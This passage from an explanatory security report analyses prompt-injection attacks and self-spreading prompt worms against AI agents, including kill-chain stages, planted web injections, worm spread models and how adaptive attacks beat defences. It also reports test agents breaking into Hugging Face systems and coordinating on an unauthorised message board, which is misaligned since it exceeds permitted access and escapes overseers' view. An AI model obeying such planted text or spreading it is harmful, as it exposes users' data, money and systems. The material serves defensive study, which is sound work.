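The two kinds of worm therefore need different remedies. Repairing a software flaw stops a conventional worm from exploiting it, whatever model the worm uses. A prompt worm may survive an update if the attacker can reword it, as Måløy did. A warning paragraph that protects an agent from persuasion doesn't protect a server with an unrepaired flaw.

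An attack can combine prompt injection with ordinary malware. In the imitation of Moltbook, the installation script changed the identity file as malware would, but an agent first had to read a post and decide to run the script. An infected agent with a command line could also download a program that attacks other machines through software flaws, including machines without agents.

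## Attacks recorded outside the laboratory

Håkon Måløy's Word worm was a demonstration on a live product, the weakest kind of evidence about real attacks. Attack text that strangers have planted for other people's agents to read is stronger evidence because it shows that somebody is attempting real attacks. Only a recorded loss shows that an attack has succeeded against a victim.

### The promptware kill chain

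Security analysts call the sequence of steps in an intrusion a kill chain. In January 2026, Brodt and colleagues proposed one for attacks on language models. They argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all term that hides how much some of these attacks resemble malware. Their own term is "promptware", meaning text, images or sound that make an application's model carry out malicious activity. The chain has seven stages:

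1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the context window through prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak overcomes the model's refusals.
3. Reconnaissance: the prompt makes the model work out what data, tools and actions it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text stays in a document store or a memory and takes effect again later.
5. Command and control: the application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
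6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other agents, applications or users.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets the intended result, such as stolen data or a payment.

Few attacks include every stage on the list. Attackers can skip or merge stages, and only command and control depends on an earlier optional stage, persistence. Reconnaissance also comes later than in a conventional intrusion, where the attacker studies the target before breaking in. In these attacks, the attacker can use the prompt to study the target from inside, which helps when they don't know what kind of application will read the prompt.

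Brodt and colleagues applied the chain to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. The table shows how many stages each entry reached, with averages calculated from those counts.

| Period | Entries | Two stages | Three stages | Four stages | Five stages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4.0 |

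Twenty-two entries therefore reached at least four stages. The paper's abstract gives the number as at least 21, and its introduction gives it as at least 15, which is also the number for the last period alone.

Brodt and colleagues describe a steady increase in coverage, but most of it came between 2023 and 2024, and 2023 has only three entries. No attack has covered more stages than Morris II, which reached five in March 2024. After 2024, the main change is in which stages appear. Persistence rose from 5 of 12 entries in 2024 to 12 of 21 in the last period, and lateral movement rose from 3 of 12 to 8 of 21. Seven of the latest 21 entries are attacks on coding assistants, which can run code and often have access to passwords and keys. The earlier periods include no attacks on coding assistants.

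### Demonstrations on live products

Brodt and colleagues chose the 36 entries for their prominence, and most are researchers' demonstrations. The table therefore records what researchers tried and published, and it can't show how often real attacks happen or how far they get. Nassi, one of Brodt's three co-authors, also co-wrote three of the nine five-stage attacks. Two of these, Morris II and the PromptWare attacks of 2024, ran on software the researchers had built rather than on live products. The first five-stage attack on a live product was Rehberger's remotely updated ChatGPT memory, in October 2024.

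Many of the other attacks worked on products that companies rely on. In ForcedLeak, text submitted through a web form made Salesforce's Agentforce leak customer records. The product trusted a list of approved web domains, one of which had expired, so an attacker could buy it for $5. In GeminiJack, an attacker only had to share a document or a calendar invitation to leak a company's data from Google's Gemini Enterprise. The security company Trail of Bits used a GitHub issue to make Copilot insert a backdoor that could pass human code review.

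The number of stages is a poor measure of danger. In two of the three-stage entries, against Anthropic's Claude and the coding agent Devin, the attacker made the agent run a program, and ordinary malware then took over the computer. The malware gave the attacker lasting access and remote control, but neither counts towards the total because no prompt was involved by then.

### Injections planted on web pages

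In April 2026, Google reported on a search for planted injections in Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion public web pages. A program first looked for well-known injection phrases. Most matches came from articles and teaching material about prompt injection, so Gemini then judged the purpose of each match, and people reviewed the results.

Many of the genuine injections were harmless, such as a hidden request for an AI reader to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to recommend their business, and others wanted to keep AI agents away, including one who sent them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several to delete the files on a reader's computer, but most looked like experiments or pranks. It saw no significant use of the more advanced data theft techniques that researchers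 published in 2025.

Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals, so the increase could be a few pages or many.

*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani, describes ten examples that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. One page contained step-by-step instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another directed agents to a donation link. Several of the others do not seem to be serious attempts at crime. One made AI summaries repeat the word "cows", and another instructed the model to refuse on copyright grounds and write a poem about corn. A page with a request for a secret key also mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so it may have been an exercise.

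Sewani concludes from these cases that attackers are using the technique as a weapon, which seems too strong for the set as a whole. He also takes the reuse of one template on several sites as a sign of organised tools, but Help Net Security points out that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

Both searches had large gaps. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and neither company searched private mailboxes, calendars or company documents, where attacks like EchoLeak and the calendar invitations take place. Both companies also looked for familiar phrases. EchoLeak's email never mentioned AI, so such a search would probably have missed it. The crudeness of the injections that Google and Forcepoint found may therefore be due as much to the search method as to the attackers.

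Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found website injections with a clearer criminal purpose. One promoted a phishing site that imitated a betting platform. Another was the first the team had observed that was meant to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Scammers have reason to try this because an automated reviewer has to read whatever the advertiser submits.

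Researchers who find planted text can rarely check whether any agent obeyed it. The fake programming library that Zscaler found is an exception, because it asked for payment in the cryptocurrency ether and anyone can inspect a wallet's transactions. According to SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*, the wallet had received some payments, but none for the small amount the site requested. The only agents known to have paid were therefore those in Zscaler's own test. Zscaler also traced ten code repositories with links to similar sites, some of which asked for money to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. The company suspects that the attacker kept the sums between $1 and $5 to stay within agents' spending limits.

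### Tools for sale on criminal forums

Criminals have begun to sell software that writes injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes generators for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The calendar tool hides its instructions in the meeting agenda. In the example Proofpoint examined, the invitation appeared in the victim's calendar before the victim accepted it, and the hidden text instructed the agent to upload data and then delete the instructions. Sellers also plan to put injections in online advertisements, which would place them on pages the attacker doesn't control.

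It is unclear how well these tools work. One generated PDF contained an instruction to email out all the user's spreadsheets, and no scanner on VirusTotal, a service that runs many virus scanners on a file, flagged it. But the instruction was in a part of the file that an agent might never read, and Proofpoint doubts it would work. Proofpoint had not established that these methods were widely used (Underhill, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*). Proofpoint's Yaniv Miron said that most reporting on the subject still comes from research and speculation (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well.

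The security company Bitsight tracked thousands of posts on 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, rose by 67% in that time. The figure combines three topics, so it doesn't show how much interest in injection alone grew. Jailbreaking was still the most discussed subject, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters. Criminals on these forums seem more interested in getting help from a model than in attacking someone else's agent.

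Some criminals attack agents' users with ordinary malware. In a campaign called FakeGit, about 7,600 fraudulent code repositories spread a malicious program, and more than 800 of them posed as agent skills or as servers that supply tools to agents. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, reports that the security company ESET also found a big rise in malicious toolsets. In FakeGit, the danger came from installing the software, and the attack didn't require a model to follow planted text.

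### Freysa and Binance

In November 2024, a participant persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to transfer about $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet it controlled. Brodt and colleagues call this the first real-world financial impact of promptware and attribute it to social engineering, such as posing as an administrator. The attack reached only three stages of their attack chain, because the participant sent the agent a message, got past its instructions and received the money.

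Freysa was a public game in which players paid to send messages to an agent instructed never to release the money, and the winner kept the pot. Calling the transfer a theft would therefore be misleading, but it does show that messages alone can get a model with sole control of a wallet to transfer real money.

In October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The theft involved an AI tool, but the tool's exact role is uncertain. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from Binance's initial report.

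In June, a Binance engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance's security team noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September, they contacted another employee with a fake job offer and got him to download a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' devices, one of which had permission to deploy software on Binance's systems. Nine days later, the attackers used stolen credentials to deploy their own program, which launched the attack on the wallets. Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, and the FBI has attributed the theft to a North Korean state hacking unit.

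Binance referred to "compromised internal AI tooling" in a statement quoted in The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* mentions a flaw in the tool but doesn't identify it. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the use of the victim's own AI was new, and that every other step was a classic technique that needed no model.

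None of these accounts mentions injected text. The attackers already controlled an employee's computer, so they may simply have given the tool commands as if they were that employee. In that case, defences against prompt injection would have made no difference. Nothing published so far rules out the possibility that they planted text for the tool to read. For now, the theft is a recorded loss in which attackers used an AI tool, but it has not been shown to involve prompt injection. Binance has said that it will release more details and that outside security companies will review the case.

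### Signs of a prompt worm in the wild

The kill chain table includes three worms: Morris II, *Prompt Infection* and AgentHopper, which spreads between coding assistants through shared code repositories. All three are research demonstrations. Among the cases discussed so far, the closest to an outbreak are the attempts that Papadopoulos and colleagues found on Moltbook, but none of them clearly kept spreading.

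None of the ten pages Forcepoint described, and none of the four kinds of generator Proofpoint found on sale, was designed to make a model copy its instructions onward. This is only weak evidence that no worm is circulating, because a worm like Morris II would be in private mailboxes and one like AgentWorm in the files of individual agents, and neither company was looking there. Providers of email and coding assistants are probably better able to spot a worm, since they may be able to see the same unusual passage appear in many accounts.

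## Reach and duration compared: single attacks, shared sources and worms

An attacker can reach many victims without a worm. One web page can reach every agent that opens it, and one poisoned document can reach everyone whose question retrieves it. The table compares the main attacks described so far. A "planting" is one piece of attacker text, such as a page, an email or a message. R, the reproduction number, is the average number of new systems that one infected system infects.

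| Attack | Attacker's effort per victim | Systems reached by one planting | Duration | What ends it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak by a user | One prompt per conversation, though the same prompt may work again | One conversation | One conversation | A new conversation, or an update to the model or its filters | Strong: repeated tests on live products |
| Injected page | Almost none after the first reader | Every agent that reads the page | Often one task per reader, for as long as the page is online | Removal of the page | Strong for tests and planted pages, weak for actual losses |
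| Poisoned store | A few texts per question, however many people ask it | Every user whose question retrieves the text | As long as the text stays in the store and ranks highly | Deletion, or documents that match better | Strong in tests, with some demonstrations on live products |
| Poisoned dialog | One altered file that the victim gives to a chatbot | One conversation per upload | One conversation | A new conversation | Weak: small open models only |
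| Poisoned memory | One page, file or email that the assistant reads | One assistant per reading | Many sessions | Deletion of the memory and any copies | Moderate: live demonstrations and some real attempts |
| Data extraction | Hundreds of queries per store, or one email per victim | One store, or one user's data | Brief access, but the attacker keeps the data | Closing the channel that lets data out | Strong: several live products, but no known victims |
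| Email worm | One email to start, then none | Depends on R | As long as the email stays in the store | Deleting every copy, or preventing new ones | Moderate: the researchers' own software, and a similar worm in Word |
| Agent-file worm | One message or package to start, sometimes a server to maintain | Depends on R | Every restart tested | A sandbox, or cleaning both the agents and the sources | Moderate: real agent software on closed networks |

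The effort column leaves out the work of developing the attack, which can be substantial even if each further victim takes no extra effort. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes a worm that travels in files that people share. The researchers had an AI agent write and test the attack text separately for each target model. This took 109 test jobs for one model and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost.

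The attacker may also have to support the attack after launching it. Cohen and colleagues point out that the attacker's role in Morris II ends with the first email. But the main version of the file-sharing worm works only while the attacker keeps a server running. Infected assistants send each new file to this server, which inserts a fresh copy of the attack text.

### Broadcast and contagion

A public page spreads an attack by broadcast, meaning that every victim gets the text from the same source. If 10,000 agents read the page and the attack succeeds 1% of the time, it compromises about 100 of them without any agent passing the text on. In contagion, each victim passes the text on, so the number of new victims depends on how many systems already have it.

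Brodt and colleagues write that movement between systems changes the ratio of injections to victims from 1:1 to 1:n. This is true of an injection emailed to one person, but an injection on a public page has many victims even before it moves to another system, as they observe elsewhere in the same paper.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats a broadcast as an outside event that doesn't count towards R. If none of the 100 compromised agents passes the text on, R is zero, however many readers the page has. Taking down the page then ends the attack, apart from anything the agents have saved. Deleting a worm's first email, however, doesn't remove the copies already in other mailboxes.

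It can be hard to tell afterwards whether a prompt spread from agent to agent or reached each agent from a shared source. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The board had roughly 1,200 participants, according to an investigation cited in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026). The agents may have told each other about the board through a hidden channel, but Wu and colleagues point out that they may also have found it independently or had the same information in their tasks. Anyone investigating a suspected worm could face the same question, although this incident was not a prompt injection.

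Some attacks reach many people through a shared source and then spread from document to document. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, gives the example of an infected market analysis on the internet. Many people could use it as a source in Copilot for Word, and their financial reports could then infect later reports.

### What the reproduction number implies

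If each infected system infects R others, the total after *n* generations, counting the first system, is

1 + R + R² + … + Rⁿ

With R = 2, six generations give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 + 64 = 127 systems. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller on average than the last, and the total approaches 1 / (1 − R). With R = 0.8, an outbreak averages five systems.

For an email worm, a rough estimate is

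R = new recipients × success rate per email

If an infected user writes to 10 new people and 20% of the emails infect the recipient, R is 2. If only 2% do, R is 0.2, and the average outbreak reaches 1.25 systems, including the first. These figures are illustrative. The 20% comes from the Morris II tests, and 2% is roughly the expected rate if the mailboxes were ten times as large.

R counts the new infections each infected user causes, regardless of how quickly they happen. At a success rate of 2%, an infected user who writes to 100 new people before anyone removes the worm infects two of them on average. A worm that stays in a mailbox for a year can therefore have a high R despite a low success rate.

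R is also only an average. If each of 10 recipients has an independent 20% chance of infection, R is 2, but the first user infects nobody in 11% of cases and about 16% of outbreaks die out by chance. *AgentWorm* is therefore wrong to say that an R above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak.

Nobody has measured R for a prompt worm among real users, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports values from a simulation. The simulation had 30 people, each with a personal assistant that had its own memory and could not contact the other assistants. The assistants read and wrote files only when their users asked them to, over up to 60 time steps. The researchers gave infected files to three of the assistants and ran the simulation 12 times, using four models.

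Assistants infected early passed the worm to an average of 1.3–2.1 others. This average (R) later fell below 1 as fewer uninfected assistants remained. The worm reached 60–80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those running the two most susceptible models.

These values partly reflect the design of the simulation. The researchers arranged the file sharing so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach everyone too easily. The attacker's server also repaired the text at every step, which helped the infection spread. In a separate test without the server, using a different model and smaller groups, one infected file led to the infection of 21% of assistants on average.

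### AgentWorm's projection for 40,000 agents

*AgentWorm* projects how its worm would spread if it got loose among all 40,000 active instances of OpenClaw. In each cycle of interaction, every infected agent contacts *k* others, and operators clean a fixed share of the infected agents. Cleaned agents can catch the worm again, so the outbreak settles at the level where new infections balance cleanups:

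equilibrium share = 1 − *c* / *b*

*b* = ln(1 + *k* × success)

*c* = −ln(1 − cleanup rate)

The logarithms convert growth and cleanup per cycle into continuous rates. For Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the five models, the success rate was 0.40. With *k* = 5, *b* is ln 3, or about 1.10. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, *c* is 0.051, and the equilibrium share of infected agents is 1 − 0.051 / 1.10, or about 95%. If they clean 50%, *c* is 0.69 and the share is 37%. For Minimax-M2.5, the most susceptible model, the shares at the same cleanup rates are 97% and 58%.

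The paper uses the label R for *k* × success, which is 2 for Kimi-K2.5, but this counts only the infections that one agent causes in a single cycle. At 5% cleanup, an agent stays infected for about 20 cycles on average, so it has many more chances to pass the worm on. The paper also reports the ratio *b* / *c*, which accounts for this and is about 21.

The researchers' formula doesn't support their conclusion that frequent cleanup alone cannot prevent a compromise of the whole population, because the outbreak dies out whenever *c* is greater than *b*. This requires cleaning more than 67% of infected agents per cycle for Kimi-K2.5 and more than 81% for Minimax-M2.5. The researchers don't specify the length of a cycle in their projection. Operators might manage such rates with weekly cycles, but hardly with cycles of a minute.

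The timing of cleanup also affects whether the projected outbreak dies out. Suppose 100 agents have the worm, each contacts one other agent per cycle, and infection succeeds at the average rate of 63%. They infect 63 more. If operators then clean half of the 163, about 82 remain infected, and the outbreak dies out over repeated cycles. If operators miss the agents infected during that cycle, they clean only 50, which leaves 113, and the outbreak grows.

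### Testing the projection's assumptions

The projection gives every agent the same number of contacts. Other models of infection among agents make similar simplifications. In *Agent Smith* (2024), agents chat in pairs, and the attacker's only work is a fixed amount at the start. The number of rounds then needed to infect nearly every agent grows with the logarithm of the population. Each infected agent meets one partner per round, so the number of infected agents can at most double each round, and going from one to a million takes at least 20 rounds. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) also pairs up all the agents each round, but lets infected agents recover by themselves. *AgentWorm* allows only outside cleanup, consistent with its finding that no agent removed the worm from its own files.

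Contacts were much more uneven in the simulation of people sharing files. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected no others, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the infections. The worm infected about one new assistant every two time steps, so it spread steadily rather than exponentially. In a larger set of tests on smaller groups, 69–100% of uninfected assistants that read an infected file caught the worm, depending on the model. But only 18–55% of the files they read were infected, so the worm's spread was limited mainly by how often assistants came across it.

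In one run, a single file infected 14 readers over 41 time steps. It accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections, counting the assistants those readers went on to infect. The file worked much like a widely read web page. In a network like this, a few popular files or agents could spread a worm faster than the uniform model predicts, while agents with few contacts might never encounter it.

*AgentWorm* plots a separate curve for each language model, as if all 40,000 agents used that model, and one curve for the average success rate. A real population would use a mix of models. If half of an agent's contacts used a model that never caught the worm, that agent would infect half as many others.

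Mixing can also make an outbreak worse. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives an example with invented numbers for two groups, one of networked agents and one of more isolated ones.

| Infected agent | New networked agents infected | New isolated agents infected |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Within either group alone, R is below 1 and the outbreak would die out. One infected networked agent leads to 1 / (1 − 0.75) = 4 infections in its own group, including itself. Those four infect 4 × 0.40 = 1.6 isolated agents, which spread the worm until about 2.9 in their group are infected. These in turn infect 2.9 × 0.55 = 1.6 networked agents. Each networked infection therefore produces 1.6 new ones through the other group, so the outbreak grows, which a company would miss if it tested each kind of agent separately.

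The 40% success rate for Kimi-K2.5 already includes up to three attempts per victim. In the projection, an agent that resists all three has the same chance of being infected at its next contact. Real agents probably refuse more consistently, so repeated contact with the same agents would infect fewer of them than the projection assumes.

In another respect, the projection is too low. It counts an infection only if the agent also carries out the attacker's harmful action, but the worm can spread without that. Kimi-K2.5 passed the worm on in 55% of trials. Using this figure instead of 40% raises the equilibrium share at 50% cleanup from 37% to 48%.

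Success also depends on how the text reaches the agent. Wu and colleagues gave agents another agent's unfinished, unsafe work and told them to continue. The agents carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases, depending on the set-up, compared with 0–5% in normal tasks. Asking directly for the same action produced rates 5–45 percentage points lower than the unfinished work did. The experiment tested a single link in a chain, and Wu and colleagues say they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining cascade.

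The projection assumes **no patching**, so a cleaned agent is immediately vulnerable again. This is realistic if operators only reset their agents. *Share-Borne AI Virus* points out that an assistant with an erased memory can catch the worm again from a file still in circulation. But operators can protect agents, for example by turning on OpenClaw's sandbox. If every cleaned agent stayed protected, the worm would eventually run out of targets, and the equilibrium share would be zero.

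In the projection, the outbreak would die out without every agent being protected, as long as the protected share is greater than 1 − *c* / *b*. For Kimi-K2.5 with five contacts, that threshold is 95% of agents at 5% cleanup and 37% at 50% cleanup, so more of either protection or cleanup reduces how much of the other is needed.

A model update might also stop many copies at once. Brodt and colleagues note that individual jailbreaks lose their effect as vendors update their models and filters. Håkon Måløy got around Microsoft's fixes by rewording his prompt, but that would not change the copies already in people's documents. An attacker who supplies the copies from a web page or a server would get around an update more easily, because changing the source changes every later copy.

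### When a worm is worse than a widely read source

A worm that starts from one system can overtake the page that compromises 100 agents at once. At R = 2, this happens in the sixth generation, when the worm's total rises from 63 to 127 systems. At R = 1.3, the low end of the simulated range, it takes 13 generations. If a generation takes a day, defenders have one or two weeks to notice the worm before it does more damage than the page did at the start. At R = 0.8, the worm would on average infect five systems before dying out.

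A worm is worse if R stays above 1 for long enough and the targets don't all read the same public source. An agent that handles only a company's internal files will never open the attacker's web page, but it may read a report from an infected agent. A worm is also harder to stop, because a single surviving copy can restart it. In the file-sharing simulation, a chain of infections could stall for more than 20 time steps and then resume, because the infected files were still in circulation.

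A widely read poisoned source is worse than a worm if many vulnerable agents already visit it and the harm is immediate, such as a payment. The attack doesn't depend on a model copying the text accurately, and the attacker can revise the page at any time. The text also doesn't have to tell models to copy it, an instruction that a detector can look for or a warning can mention. For now, a poisoned source seems the more likely way to reach many victims, because strangers have already planted injections on public pages, while nobody has recorded a prompt worm that kept spreading outside a test.

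An attacker could also use a page to start a worm, which would compromise more agents even if it could not sustain itself. If the page compromises 100 agents and each starts a chain with R = 0.8, the total averages 100 × 5 = 500 compromised agents.

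## Defences and what they achieve

Defenders can end a worm outbreak by lowering the chance that each contact infects an agent, by cutting the number of contacts, or by cleaning infected agents faster. Against an attack on a single victim, they can make the model less likely to obey injected text, or limit the harm when it does. A defence that does one of these well may not help with the others. For example, a perfect sandbox doesn't stop a model from repeating a false claim.

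### Training models to ignore injected instructions

Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator's instructions first, the user's second and tool outputs last. The model should then ignore a command planted in an email but still use the rest of the email to finish the user's task.

To teach this, developers need examples of attacks, but a model trained on a fixed set may learn to resist only those. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, alongside the models that defend against it, a method called self-play. Each round starts with an ordinary task, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal such as sending out an API key. The attacker tries attacks on the defender, sees how it responds, revises them and submits one. It earns a reward if that attack works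 and keeps to the rules, while the defender earns one for resisting and completing its task. In early tests with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI trained it against many defenders.

OpenAI's July announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios on a copy of Gray Swan's arena, compared with 13% for people. One of its methods was to write text that resembles the target model's own reasoning, which fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that style can outweigh a label. The success rate of such attacks reached 95% or more on GPT-5.1 but was below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

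OpenAI also reported that, on its hardest direct-injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. In these tests, the attacker usually writes the user's message and tries to make the model break a rule set by the operator, such as keeping a PIN secret. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the model resists injections planted in emails and web pages, which OpenAI tested separately.

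GPT-Red's success rate with those indirect injections against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in the copied arena, and none of the attacks people wrote for the original competition worked. GPT-5.6 did worse on tests Wallace and colleagues kept out of its training, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and a whole category of coding tasks. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests, depending on the test, though scoring errors account for some of the failures.

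The tests also left out several attacks that matter for worms. GPT-Red could change one tool response or a few ordinary files, but never a privileged file such as AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for a coding agent. It had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. Because GPT-Red supplied both the training attacks and many of the tests, an attacker who used different methods might do better. Håkon Måløy's Word worm worked with GPT-5.6, and the file-sharing worm reached most simulated assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, though its developers needed thousands of test jobs to achieve this. It is unclear whether Luna had the same training as Sol.

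### Larger collections of attacks

In a study by He, Wang and colleagues (*PIPETTE*, 2026), agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests, as Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (November 2026). The researchers ran two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against small models on 560 practice tasks and kept every injection that worked. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and yielded 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and yielded 4,282.

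The researchers then trained the models on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model copies recorded examples of correct behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the task itself and receives a reward when it finishes without obeying the injection. The table shows the attack success rate on 40 new tasks, using the worst result from three unfamiliar attacks.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's collection | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
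|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

Each of the 40 tasks counts for 2.5 percentage points. The gap in the first row is eight tasks, but the others are only one or two, which could easily be chance. Zorz adds that the researchers chose these 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected model, so the rates describe tasks already known to be vulnerable. The comparison also uses collections from two different programs. It doesn't show that adding attacks to a collection makes an agent worse, or that the trained agents were easier to hijack than untrained ones.

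He and colleagues think the cause is repetition. An attack program that finds one working trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, can keep earning rewards by rewording it for each new task. Their own program, PIPETTE, uses a language model to describe how each successful attack works and lists the techniques. It gives an extra reward for attacks that the list doesn't explain. On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE produced the largest collection, with 8,299 injections, and the most resistant agents. After reinforcement learning on this collection, the most successful attack worked on the agents 20% of the time. The size of the collection was evidently not the problem, and the result agrees with OpenAI's experience that a varied set of defenders produces more varied attacks.

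Training can also make an agent less useful. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's collection cut Llama-8B's completion of ordinary tasks from 40% to 15%, perhaps because the model learned to stop whenever a document contained anything like a command. PIPETTE's full training method avoids this by having the agent check whether each planned action serves the user's request. It also rewards each word that the model would be more likely to write if told to ignore the injection. The resulting agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before training.

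### Filters and the base-rate problem

An operator can put a classifier in front of the model instead of changing the model itself. The classifier is usually a smaller model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each incoming email or page, and the surrounding program drops anything that scores above a threshold.

As with Virtual Donkey, most of the alarms may be false, because few documents contain an attack. If *r* is the share of documents that contain an injection, *t* the share of injections the filter catches, and *f* the share of clean documents it wrongly flags, then

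share of flags that are real = *r* × *t* / (*r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a company receives a million emails and 100 of them contain injections. A filter that catches 95% of injections finds 95 of them. If it also flags 1% of clean emails, it raises 9,999 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of the emails it flags contain injections. The company must either lose about 10,000 genuine emails or pay someone to read them. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%, there are only about 100 false alarms and roughly half the flagged emails contain injections, but a threshold that strict will usually let more attacks through.

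Correctly flagging an injection can also stop the user's task, because many filters discard the whole document. He et al. tested a filter called PromptGuard against injections that forge turns of a conversation. It reduced their success rate on Qwen3-4B from 46% to 0.2%, but the agent then completed only 16% of the users' tasks, half as many as with no filter. PromptGuard was much less effective against injections that imitate descriptions of the agent's tools, 31% of which still succeeded.

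### Attackers who adapt

Those tests used fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences. Reported attack success rates had been near zero for most of these defences. One attack method kept a pool of candidate injections and repeatedly used a language model to rewrite the best ones. The table shows some of the results.

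| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text from outside material | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside material | Above 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request, and flags any tool call that recurs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

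The benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against Meta-SecAlign. Many of the injections that got past the classifiers looked like ordinary office notes, for example a company policy that required one more step before the user's task. A filter can't block such text without also blocking many real notes. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition, and together they succeeded in every scenario.

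The attacking program had an advantage against the classifiers because it could see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider normally can't. Nasr and colleagues also put no limit on the attacker's effort, because they wanted to learn whether each defence could be broken. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, and most of the injections that Google and Forcepoint found on public websites were unsophisticated.

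A stronger attacker would probably break PIPETTE's agents more often than the attacks in He and colleagues' tests did. They ran two adaptive attacks with about 250 attempts per task, and the attacks succeeded against the fully trained agents at most 10% of the time. But the same attacks succeeded only 12.5% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, which Nasr and colleagues broke 96% of the time. The two studies used different models and tasks, but He and colleagues also used a small attacking model, with 4 billion parameters.

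Logging may expose an attacker who needs hundreds of attempts. David C recommends recording the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, because a run of failed calls can reveal someone refining an attack. This works only if the attacker practises on the defender's system, and not on his own account or a copy of the software.

### The Rule of Two, approval and sandboxes

A model may sometimes obey a stranger's instructions, but the operator can limit the resulting harm. David C, citing a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, writes that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a stranger's email, an agent should be able to do only what the operator would let the stranger do.

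Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this kind of thinking into a checklist. Within one session, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

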